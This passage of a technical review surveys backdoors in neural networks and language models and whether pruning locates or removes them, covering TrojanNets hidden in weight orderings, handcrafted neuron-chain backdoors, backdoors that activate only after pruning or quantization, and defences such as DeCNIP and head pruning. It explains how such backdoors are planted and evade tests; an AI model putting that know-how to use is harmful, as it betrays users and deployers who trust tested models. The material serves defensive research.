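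An unused direction also doesn't have to correspond to an unused weight. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, which on clean data are both 1 for a dog and both −1 for a cat. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "dog" if the result is positive. The clean data vary in only one of two directions, so the capacity is at least one. The trigger adds 2 to x₁ and subtracts 2 from x₂. Suppose clean training gives the weights (1, 1) and poisoned training gives (3, −1).

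| Weights | Clean dog | Clean cat | Cat with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), clean training | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| (3, −1), poisoned training | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| (3, 0), second weight deleted | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| (0, −1), first weight deleted | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The poisoned classifier gives the same outputs as the clean one on clean pictures, but it labels a cat with the trigger "dog". Deleting the second weight leaves the backdoor working, and deleting the first ruins the clean task, so no mask removes the backdoor and keeps the task. Changing the weights back to (1, 1) would do both. The backdoor depends on the difference between the two weights, and pruning can only delete one weight or the other.

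### A single neuron that learns the trigger

The theorem says whether an attack is possible, but not how conspicuous the trigger has to be. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve that problem exactly for a very small model. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in the trigger's direction, and relabels them. The model is a single neuron with a squared term:

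f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The sign of f gives the predicted class. The first part of f is a linear classifier. The squared term depends on how far the input lies along a direction u, and β scales that term.

Without the squared term, training on poisoned data tilts w toward the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger shifts an input by α in that same direction, so it changes the output by an amount proportional to πα². If the neuron learns the feature, so that u points along the trigger, training makes β proportional to πα². The squared response to the trigger is proportional to α², so the trigger then changes the output by an amount proportional to πα⁴.

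To move the output by a certain amount as the poison gets rarer, the attacker needs α to grow as π^(−1/2) without feature learning, but only as π^(−1/4) with it. The table uses the paper's formulas for rare poison, with a clean accuracy of 93% and a target ASR of 90%. It assumes the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and measures α in standard deviations of the clean data along that direction.

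| Poison fraction π | π^(−1/2) | π^(−1/4) | α needed without feature learning | α needed with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3.2 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 251 | 19 |

When poisoned examples are a hundred times rarer, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong in the linear model and about three times as strong in the other.

Seddik and Seddik present this as the theory behind the finding that language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, but it fits only loosely. With 20 times as much clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, their law requires a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, whereas in the language-model experiments the extra clean data made the attack only slightly harder. The capacity theorem fits better on this point, because its number of poisoned examples doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

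The squared term is "spare" in the strict sense because training on clean data sets β to exactly zero, and only the poison makes it nonzero. The formulas imply that when the poison is rare enough, deleting this term would remove the backdoor and leave clean accuracy unchanged.

It is also good evidence that having the spare parameter isn't enough to make the attack easier. If u stays fixed in a random direction, the neuron has the same number of parameters and β is still idle on clean data. But in a 784-pixel image, the size of a standard handwritten digit, a random direction typically has only about 1/28, or 4%, of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. The easier scaling law applies only when that share exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 32% at a poison fraction of 1% and 10% at 0.01%, so the attack still follows the linear law at both fractions. When Seddik and Seddik trained u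 by gradient descent with the other parameters, the overlap reached 60% to 95%.

They also trained a larger network twice, once with its features nearly frozen and once with features that could change. Both versions had the same architecture and number of weights, but the one that learned features needed a smaller trigger at every poison fraction, on synthetic data and three image datasets. This is the best evidence against the idea that size is the cause, because size did not vary. The other tests of the theory are weaker than they look. The single-neuron "MNIST" result (97% ASR with feature learning and 15% without, at 1% poison) comes from artificial data with the same averages and covariances as real digits.

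The formulas also imply that a trigger needs the least strength in directions where the clean data hardly vary. (The paper's text states the opposite, but its definition of trigger strength divides by the variation.) In the extreme case, the data don't vary at all in some direction, and this unused direction gives a linear classifier its memorisation capacity. In both theories, then, a backdoor is possible mainly because some inputs never occur in clean data. Deleting idle weights doesn't remove those inputs, and a network that can still learn the features its own task needs can probably learn one more for the trigger.

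## Hiding a second network inside a benign one

Researchers have hidden a complete second network in the weights of a benign one, with both networks using every weight. Other designs give a backdoor its own neurons. Because the designer decides where the hidden function goes, these networks are a good test of what real separation between the hidden and benign functions looks like and whether pruning can detect it.

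Pruning can also activate a backdoor. Attackers can build networks that behave normally until someone compresses them, so a clean test result for the full network is weak evidence that the compressed one is safe.

### Two networks from one set of weights

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, imagined an industrial spy who wants to smuggle out a company's secret model. The spy trains a harmless-looking network for public release, and an accomplice uses a secret key to reorder its weights and recover the secret model. Guo and colleagues call the hidden network a TrojanNet. It isn't a backdoor in this report's sense, because no input to the public network activates it.

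A layer with four weights is enough to show the principle. It has two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,
y₂ = w₃x₁ + w₄x₂.

The answer is "first" if y₁ is larger and "second" if y₂ is. With the weights (4, 1, 3, 2), the difference y₁ − y₂ is x₁ − x₂, so the answer shows which input is larger. Swapping the second and fourth weights gives (4, 2, 3, 1). The difference is now x₁ + x₂, so the answer shows whether the sum of the inputs is positive.

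| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Weights (4, 1, 3, 2) | Weights (4, 2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 9 and 8, "first" | 10 and 7, "first" |
| (1, 2) | 6 and 7, "second" | 8 and 5, "first" |
| (−1, −2) | −6 and −7, "first" | −8 and −5, "second" |

In a full-sized network, the key generates a different reordering, or permutation, for each layer. If w stands for the weights in their public order and w_π for the same weights in the secret order, training minimises

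loss_public(w) + loss_secret(w_π).

Each weight receives two corrections at every training step, one for its position in the public network and one for its position in the secret network.

Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four image datasets at once, with a different key for each, and compared it with four networks trained separately.

| Dataset | Accuracy, separate network | Accuracy, four tasks in one network |
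|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.6% | 97.5% |

These networks weren't fully disguised, because each task had its own batch-normalisation parameters, and an inspector who found four sets would be suspicious. A different kind of normalisation avoids this, but sharing then reduces accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.4% for a separate network to 90.0% for one shared by all four tasks.

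In another experiment, they trained ten networks for the same task in one ResNet-50. On average, these networks were only 1.5 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a network trained alone, and 2.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Averaging the predictions of several such networks improved accuracy about as much as it does for independent networks with similar capacity, so the networks seem to have learned different solutions. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or 2.5 million per network, which is well above the 274,000 that ResNet-20 uses to learn CIFAR-10.

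The experiment shows that ResNet-50 has plenty of spare capacity, but the public and secret networks both use all the shared weights, so no mask can remove one and leave the other untouched. Deleting a filter from the public network removes weights scattered throughout the secret one. Magnitude pruning within a layer removes the same weights from both, because a weight's size doesn't depend on its position. Researchers who prune to find the hidden function therefore have no reason to expect either a winning trojan ticket or a clean subnetwork.

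### What the hardness proof covers

Guo and colleagues also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permutation of a network's weights brings its average loss on a labelled dataset below a threshold L, for a given loss function. No fast method is known for solving every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof encodes known hard problems as linear models with a single list of weights. It shows that some cases are hard, but not that typical trained networks are, and it doesn't address detecting sparse signals planted in random weights. It also doesn't rule out finding a hidden network in other ways, such as by noticing the extra normalisation parameters. If the key comes from a memorable password, an inspector who knows the secret task could try likely passwords.

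Even a fast solution to the problem wouldn't reliably detect a TrojanNet, because a suitable permutation can make an ordinary network perform a second task that nobody hid in it. Guo and colleagues took a network trained only on CIFAR-100 and rearranged its weights to match those of a CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.4% for one trained on the task.

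A benign network can hide a second one in the order of its weights because a permutation can hold so much information. One layer of ResNet-50 has 36,864 weights, and specifying their order takes about 506,000 bits, or nearly 14 bits per weight. The order can therefore carry most of the second network by itself, so finding an order that produces an accurate network is weaker evidence that someone planted it than finding a secret key that does. A key has only a few hundred bits, so one that produces an accurate network is strong evidence of planting. Masks over random weights are also hard to interpret, since a large enough search can find abilities that training never put there.

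### Backdoors written into a few neurons

The attack in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* gives the backdoor its own parameters. It overwrites a chain of neurons, usually one channel per layer, with a tiny network that detects the trigger. The chain has no connections to the neurons beside it, and its output raises the target class's score. The attacker needs to know the architecture but not the weights, so the same chain works in any network with that architecture.

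The paper reports results for ten separately trained networks of each type on CIFAR-10. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Network | Median ASR | Median clean accuracy lost | Largest clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.7% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-110 | 99.7% | 3.5 | 65.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.7% | 9.4 | 19.3 |

In the finished network, the chain is necessary and sufficient for the backdoor and almost separate from the clean task. But the clean task sometimes needed the neurons that the chain replaced. VGG-16 has wide layers, so losing one channel from each has little effect. ResNet-110's layers are much narrower, and in one network clean accuracy fell from 93% to 28%, apparently because the overwritten channels were so important. Some of the losses may also come from the chain responding to clean images by mistake.

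Fine-Pruning failed to remove the chain, even though the chain is well isolated from the clean task. It removed an ordinary poisoned backdoor completely, but the chain still had an ASR of 99% after clean accuracy had fallen to 70%. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures. The chain's neurons in the last convolutional layer can be active on clean pictures, because the chain has to distinguish triggered from clean pictures only at its final output.

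Trigger inversion also failed on the network with the chain. It found a mask with a total size above 40 that looked like a bird, the target class, whereas on the poisoned network it found one below 5 that matched the real trigger. The rest of the network affects the search much more than one narrow chain does. Inspecting the weights directly might work better, since an isolated chain has zeros where its connections to other neurons would normally be.

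Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited existing weights instead of inserting a separately trained chain. They looked for neurons whose removal had little effect on accuracy, then strengthened a path through them from the trigger to the target class. The attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy usually fell by no more than three percentage points. The attack needed as few as 50 sample images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for similar results.

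They found that they could alter about 90% of the filters in their convolutional networks, one at a time, with an accuracy loss below 5%. A network may still need some of these filters, because it might work without any one of several similar filters but not without all of them.

Hong and colleagues avoided filters that were inactive on clean images, and Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate (ASR) between 81% and 96%. It isn't clear how much this precaution helped, because on CIFAR-10 ordinary data-poisoning backdoors survived Fine-Pruning slightly better, with an ASR of at least 93%.

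They argue that no defence can stop every handcrafted backdoor, since an attacker who knows the defence can design around it. They base this claim on an analogy with malicious software and don't prove it. They suggest that the trainer instead supply a cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed procedure, although efficient proofs of this kind didn't exist for neural networks at the time.

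### Backdoors that appear after compression

An attacker can also rely on the user to apply the mask. Suppose one weight of 1 carries the trigger's signal to the target class, and ten weights of −0.1 cancel it, so the full network doesn't respond to the trigger. If the user then applies magnitude pruning, it removes the ten small weights and activates the backdoor.

Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, trained image classifiers to classify triggered pictures correctly at full size but give the attacker's answer once compressed. When pruning removed 30% of a network, the average attack success rate rose to between 89.5% and 99.4%, depending on the architecture and dataset. Before pruning, the networks were almost as accurate on triggered pictures as on clean ones, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have seen very little evidence of the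 backdoor.

They did the same with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This is possible because different networks can become identical once their weights are rounded. ASR exceeded 99% in half of the settings but varied widely in others. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicates a similar attack from a different paper and reports ASR above 90% at 8 bits for both an ordinary backdoor and one designed to activate only after quantization.

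The same idea works in language models. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained harmful behaviour into weights that pruning would probably keep. They then cancelled it by adjusting at most 5% of the weights, chosen because pruning would probably delete them. Pruning switches the behaviour on, so the prompt needs no trigger, and ASR here means the share of test prompts that produce the behaviour. In one experiment, they aimed to make the pruned model mention McDonald's when answering unrelated questions. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the ASR was 0.1% before pruning and 98.8% after the Wanda pruning method removed half its weights.

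The attack's success varied across settings. When the same model was pruned with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, its output mentioned McDonald's 34% of the time at 50% sparsity and 9% of the time at 20% sparsity.

To test their explanation, Egashira and colleagues restored some of the deleted weights. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests, with Wanda pruning half the weights.

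| Model | Before pruning | After pruning | Cancelling weights restored | Defender's best guess restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.0% | 80.7% | 5.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.3% | 93.0% | 14.0% | 75.3% |

Pruning raised the rate much less in models without the attack, to between 4% and 22%. Restoring the cancelling weights almost completely hid the behaviour again. But a defender doesn't know exactly which weights these are, and restoring the weights that the pruning method ranked lowest hid the behaviour much less effectively.

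In these models, a small, identifiable set of weights cancels the harmful behaviour, while the behaviour itself can be spread across half the network. This complicates the search for backdoor subnetworks, because a pruned network may have a backdoor that the full network would never show if pruning removed the weights that suppressed it.

### Testing and countermeasures

Tian and colleagues recommend testing a network in the form that will be deployed. They ran two detectors on their CIFAR-10 networks before and after pruning: Neural Cleanse, which uses trigger inversion, and MNTD, a classifier trained on thousands of clean and backdoored networks. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Each figure comes from only five backdoored networks and ten clean ones.

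| Network | MNTD, before | MNTD, after | Neural Cleanse, before | Neural Cleanse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| MobileNet | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Testing after compression helped a lot here but doesn't guarantee detection. When the attacker prepared for a range of pruning rates, Neural Cleanse scored only 0.18 on the compressed VGG-16 networks.

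The user who compresses the model is in the best position to run these tests, since a public repository can't anticipate every pruning method and setting. Testing the parts separately may not be enough. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who doesn't know how the user will quantize the model and supplies only an adapter, a small set of extra weights for an existing model, so the trusted base model would pass any test by itself.

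Some defences try to make compression safer. The pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda use sample text to decide which weights matter. When Egashira and colleagues replaced that text with harmful requests and refusals, compliance with harmful requests after SparseGPT pruning fell from 36–89% to below 4%, but the models lost three or four points on general benchmarks. The same change barely helped with Wanda. Briefly fine-tuning a pruned model on refusals also worked well, but the user has to know which behaviour to look for. Fine-tuning on general instruction data didn't remove the harmful behaviour.

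For quantized language models, *ReQOR* (2026) uses the full-precision version as a reference for repairs. It can serve as a reference because the attacker has to make it behave well to pass inspection. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) instead proposes task arithmetic, which edits a model by adding or subtracting differences between sets of weights.

A TrojanNet calls for a different defence because its public network never performs the secret task. The defender can reorder neurons, together with their connections, without changing what the public network computes. In the four-weight example, if the inputs come from two neurons in an earlier layer, swapping those neurons changes the stored weights from (4, 1, 3, 2) to (1, 4, 2, 3). The accomplice still swaps the second and fourth weights, which now gives (1, 3, 2, 4). The difference between the outputs becomes −(x₁ + x₂), so the secret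 layer gives the opposite of the intended answer.

Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, developed a reordering that moves every weight in a language model, compared with about 60% for an earlier method. They designed it to disrupt malware hidden in the weights, and in their tests no hidden data remained readable. They didn't test it on a hidden network, but a TrojanNet should fail for the same reason unless the accomplice can work out the original order.

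Reordering changes the model's outputs slightly, because the order of addition affects how computers round the results. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the most likely next token stayed the same about 98.7% of the time, and the overall change was smaller than that from mild quantization. Reordering doesn't protect against backdoors in the visible network, since it preserves that network's behavior. It also leaves the size of each weight unchanged, so magnitude pruning would still delete the weights that were cancelling a hidden backdoor.

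## Pruning heads, layers and neurons in backdoored language models

Pruning gives less clear results in language models than in image classifiers. Removing half of a model's attention heads or MLP layers weakens some backdoors slightly more than it weakens general ability, and others about as much. The most effective method so far cuts the average attack success rate from 65% to about 3% by weakening roughly 0.1% of the neurons. But deleting those neurons nearly destroys the model's ability to write code, so they aren't specific to the backdoor.

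Most of these methods don't need the trigger, unlike masks trained on triggered examples.

### What can be removed from a transformer

Each layer of a transformer has two parts: the attention heads and then an MLP, a small network of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, give the MLP's formula in most recent models as

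output = (σ(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_in)) W_out,

where x is the list of numbers that represents the position and σ is a smooth switching function. Each entry in the large bracket is a neuron. Deleting one removes a column from W_gate and W_in and a row from W_out.

Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream x instead of replacing it, so the model still runs without a given head or MLP. Researchers can therefore remove whole heads, MLP layers, neurons or single weights. They can also weaken a component without removing it, or flatten a head's attention so that it no longer focuses on particular words.

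### Removing half of the model

*ToxScreen* presents a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. It tests whether backdoors are more localised than general abilities by pruning the models in five ways: removing attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. It applies each method at 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity and measures general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

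One type of backdoor suppresses refusals, so that a trigger such as "pls" makes the model answer harmful requests. Another, sentiment steering, makes the model's answers strongly negative. The table shows the results at 50% sparsity.

| Backdoor | What pruning removed | ASR, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Half the attention heads | 21%, 10% | 58%, 43–45% |
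| Refusal suppression | Half the MLP layers | 21%, 7% | 58%, 43–45% |
| Refusal suppression | Half the individual weights | 21%, 2% | 58%, 30% |
| Sentiment steering | Half the heads or MLP layers | 46%, 26% | 58%, 44% |

The paper concludes that refusal suppression uses a sparser circuit than the knowledge behind MMLU, because the pruned model kept about three quarters of its MMLU score but lost at least half of its attack success rate (ASR). However, random guessing would still earn 43% of the original MMLU score. The model kept only 55% to 61% of its above-chance score. It kept 48% of its ASR after losing half its heads and 33% after losing half its MLP layers, so most of the evidence for a localised backdoor comes from the MLP layers. For sentiment steering, the model kept almost equal shares of its ASR (57%) and its above-chance MMLU score (58%).

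Another problem with the refusal figures is that some of these models answer harmful requests even without the trigger. Among the strongest refusal backdoors at each model size, the rate without the trigger ranged from 0% to 45% and averaged 15.5%. If the rate was similar across all the pruned models, most of the 21% would have occurred without the trigger.

Pruning may also affect the two scores in opposite directions. The refusal test counts an answer as a success only if it carries out the harmful request, so a model too damaged to write a usable answer looks safe even if the trigger still stops it from refusing. In the sentiment test, a language model judges whether the answer is dramatically negative "rather than calm, neutral, or professional". Broken text is unlikely to seem calm or professional, so the judge may count it as negative.

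This could explain why the sentiment backdoor's ASR rose to between 61% and 81% at 90% sparsity, even though MMLU accuracy fell to chance. It would be surprising if the backdoor had become stronger while the rest of the model failed.

Testing pruned clean models would help to settle this. *ToxScreen* has a clean model for every configuration, trained on the same data without the poisoned examples, but reports no scores for pruned versions of these models. If the pruned clean models also answered "negative" 61% to 81% of the time, the backdoor would not be the cause of the rise. Scoring the pruned backdoored models without the trigger would be just as useful.

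Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite about refusals, that suppressing them is harder to keep separate from clean behaviour than steering sentiment is. Backdoors were planted with a penalty on any change, on clean inputs, in the model's outputs or in its activations in the first half of the layers. A backdoor with its own parameters should be easy to plant under this constraint. Sentiment steering reached an average ASR of 68%, excluding one model that the training had broken. Refusal suppression reached only 9%, compared with 39% under ordinary training. Excluding the broken model raises the 9% to about 12%.

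### Weakening a thousandth of the neurons

Li, Han and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, targets refusal-suppressing backdoors. It first searches for text that acts like a trigger:

1. Put three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests.
2. Use gradients to find replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) that bring the model's output closer to its output on harmless requests.
3. Try a batch of random single replacements and keep the best.
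4. Keep the resulting string as a trigger if it produces harmful answers often enough, and repeat.

In the experiments, "often enough" meant 90% of the original trigger's ASR, a figure that a real defender wouldn't have.

DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on triggered harmful requests, A_trig, with its average on harmless requests and untriggered harmful ones, A_normal. It flags the neuron if both averages are positive and

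A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ.

With the Llama 2 settings of η = 1 and λ = 0.25, the method flags a neuron whose activation rises from 4 to 6. In two of the three weight matrices, it also flags neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η. It then multiplies the flagged neurons' weights by 0.1. This affected between 0.04% and 0.13% of neurons.

The table gives averages over four backdoors. The coding score is the share of problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark that the model solves on its first attempt.

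| Model | ASR before | ASR after, original triggers | ASR after, found triggers | Coding score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 10.5% | 9.4% | 11.3%, 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 49.0%, 47.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 45.9%, 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 74.8%, 73.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 80.8%, 79.2% |

For found triggers on Qwen3, the paper's summary gives 0.01%, but its four individual results average 2.1%. On a sixth model, Llama 2 70B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. In some models, conversation quality fell a little more than coding performance. For example, Llama 3.1's MT-Bench score fell from 7.9 to 7.2 out of ten.

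These results are strong for a defence, but they don't locate a separate backdoor. Fine-Pruning selects neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, whereas DeCNIP's main rule requires neurons to be active on them already. Li, Han and colleagues also varied how much they weakened the flagged neurons, using a backdoor with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI". Each cell below gives ASR, then the coding score.

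| Model | Weights unchanged | Weights cut to a quarter | Weights cut to a tenth | Weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5%, 48.9% | 1.8%, 48.5% | 1.0%, 47.9% | 0.1%, 0.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5%, 81.0% | 41.7%, 79.5% | 4.7%, 79.3% | 0.4%, 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.5%, 60.4% | 8.6%, 59.1% | 4.8%, 57.4% | 4.2%, 1.6% |

Deleting 0.1% of the neurons left models that could hardly program. In the terms of the first section, both the backdoor and the clean task need these neurons. DeCNIP works because weakening them disables the backdoor before it disables the clean task. The threshold η is absolute, so it probably favours neurons with large activations, which may matter for many tasks. A useful control would be to weaken equally active neurons chosen without any trigger.

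### Triggers or ordinary jailbreaks?

The same paper reports that more than one string can trigger a backdoor. On Llama 2, "Discussing OpenAI" had an attack success rate of 66% on 50 harmful questions, "cussing OpenAI" had 70%, and "AI" alone had 42%. On Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" had a rate of 50%, but "gic" had only 6%.

All these alternatives are fragments of the real trigger, and the paper gives no comparable figure for an unrelated word or for no trigger. So the 42% for "AI" may partly reflect a model that now answers many harmful requests even without a trigger. *ToxScreen* guards against this by also training each model to refuse the same requests when the trigger is absent. Even so, one of its backdoors, trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden, also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an ASR of up to 97%.

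The strings that DeCNIP found are harder to interpret. They look like gibberish (for example, "bear.Inject tactic") and have no apparent connection to the planted triggers, yet they worked about as well. Li, Han and colleagues regard them as latent triggers of the backdoor. But *ToxScreen* tried three similar gradient searches, and none recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general jailbreaks, text that gets a model to comply with harmful requests without using the backdoor.

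If DeCNIP's strings are jailbreaks too, the flagged neurons may be involved in complying with harmful requests in general, and the planted triggers may act through them. This would explain how the method disables triggers it never finds. Running the procedure on the original, clean models would test this. If it found equally effective strings and flagged mostly the same neurons, those neurons would be very unlikely to be specific to the backdoor.

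### Pruning attention heads

Work on attention heads began with BERT, a 2018 language model used mostly to classify text. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found heads that normally attend to a telling word, such as "brilliant" in a film review, but switch to the trigger word when it appears. It pruned these heads and concluded that they were the main cause of the wrong answers. Choosing heads this way requires knowing the trigger. PURE, which Zhao, Xu and Yuan introduced in 2024, instead prunes heads whose attention varies little.

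Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried six ways of choosing which heads to prune without knowing the trigger, using a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The gradient-based method ranks heads by how strongly the loss on clean reviews depends on them. It prunes the least important heads until clean accuracy falls below 85%, restores the last few it pruned, and fine-tunes the model on clean data. Four other methods choose heads by variance, by uncertainty, by reinforcement learning or at random, and the sixth adds a penalty on the weights to the gradient-based method.

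One trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and the other was a biblical or poetic style. The table shows how often negative reviews with the trigger were classified as positive.

| Treatment | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| PURE | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7% | 30.3% |
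| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Layer-wise pruning | 37.4% | 33.0% |

The best pruning methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 percentage points on one trigger and 7 on the other. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, without pruning, came within two points of the best result for each trigger. Its results varied by nearly four points between runs, so removing heads may not have helped. Layer-wise pruning removed 20% of heads in the early layers and up to 80% in the deepest ones, on the assumption that backdoors are in the deeper layers. It was among the least effective methods.

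Some of the remaining errors may not come from the backdoor, because rewriting a review in biblical language can obscure its meaning. Chapagain and colleagues don't report how often a clean model misclassifies the same reviews.

Head pruning works better against single-word triggers than against sentence-level ones. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested PURE in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*. On a BERT sentiment classifier, PURE reduced the attack success rate to 17% when the trigger was an inserted word and to 35% when it was a sentence structure. They suggest that a single word draws a few heads' attention strongly enough to make those heads detectable, while a sentence-level trigger spreads attention over many words. The gap was smaller on Llama 2 7B, where the rates were 33% and 40%.

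Jin and colleagues' own method retrains suspicious heads instead of removing them. Given a suspicious input, it finds heads whose attention patterns have become unusually similar to other heads' and trains them to behave like the heads it classifies as safe. In the BERT sentiment classifiers, this step alone lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and fine-tuning then recovered most of the loss. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to information that the suspicious heads carry for the ordinary task, so these heads, like DeCNIP's neurons, seem to serve both that task and the backdoor.

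They also found sentiment steering harder to remove than a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests. Their method left an average ASR of 21.5% for sentiment steering and 12.7% for refusal. They think this is because refusals are narrow, while sentiment can affect word choice throughout an answer. This fits *ToxScreen*'s pruning results, although its refusal backdoor has the opposite effect on the model's behaviour. However, CleanGen, a defence that acts on generated tokens rather than heads, had a smaller gap in the same direction (29% against 25%). So the difference may partly reflect how hard it is to suppress a tone, regardless of where the backdoor is in the model.

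### Disabling one head at a time

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, disabled single attention heads to find out which layers a backdoor depends on. To disable a head, they made each position attend equally to itself and all earlier positions, so the head still passed information along but no longer selected which information to pass.

Their first model was a Qwen2.5 7B that began its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year 2024". In the most sensitive layer, flattening any one head reduced the attack success rate by between 39.8% and 43.2%. This range is surprisingly narrow, because if a few heads carried the trigger's signal, flattening them should have reduced the rate far more than flattening the others. The backdoor may instead have been sensitive to any disturbance in that layer.

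The second model had learned its backdoor from poisoned human feedback, and a trigger word made it answer harmful requests. The table shows the average drop in attack success rate (ASR) across the heads in a layer when the team flattened one head at a time. The "After" results come from the same model after the team had trained two more backdoors into it.

| Fall in ASR | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
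|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
| After | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

An average of 97% means that nearly every head in layers 5 and 11 was individually necessary for the backdoor. But Lin and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the models with flattened heads, so the results don't show that any head was separate from the clean task.

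Gibberish can't explain the drops in ASR in this second model. It would have raised ASR, because any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. In the first model, gibberish would have lowered ASR, because an attack counted as successful only if the answer began with "Aha".

The bottom row suggests that further training can change a backdoor's location, since the sensitive layers moved from 5 and 11 to 4, 6 and 7. The comparison is not exact, because the new backdoors also replace the old one's answer with their own, so the two rows may describe different responses to the same trigger.

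*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) tested more directly whether a backdoor shares heads with ordinary behaviour. It studied triggers that make a model switch language, and identified the heads that matter for them using activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output. It identified a second set of heads by comparing ordinary French, German, Italian or Spanish contexts with English ones. The paper measured the overlap between the two sets and concluded that the triggers reuse existing language circuits.

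That is perhaps to be expected for this kind of backdoor. The model can already write French, so the attacker only has to add a part that recognises the trigger and connect it to that ability. Refusal suppression is similar, because the model can already answer questions.

### Whether it matters how the backdoor was planted

An attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples or by editing its weights directly. Editing changes fewer weights, so edited backdoors might seem easier to prune. The table shows results from Li, Han and colleagues, averaged over five models. "General pruning" is a method for reducing the computing resources needed to run a model, and "gradient-based" is Chapagain and colleagues' method for pruning heads.

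| Backdoor and how it was planted | No defence | General pruning | PURE | Gradient-based | DeCNIP, original triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit, editing | 68.9% | 32.4% | 40.0% | 36.2% | 1.4% |
| JailbreakEdit, editing | 43.5% | 14.0% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 3.3% |
| VPI, fine-tuning | 73.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% | 35.8% | 3.8% |
| SleeperAgent, fine-tuning | 74.9% | 37.2% | 37.5% | 34.8% | 1.6% |

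BadEdit was about as hard to remove as the two fine-tuned backdoors. JailbreakEdit was easier to remove, but it was also weaker to begin with. So the way a backdoor was planted doesn't predict much here about how hard it is to remove.

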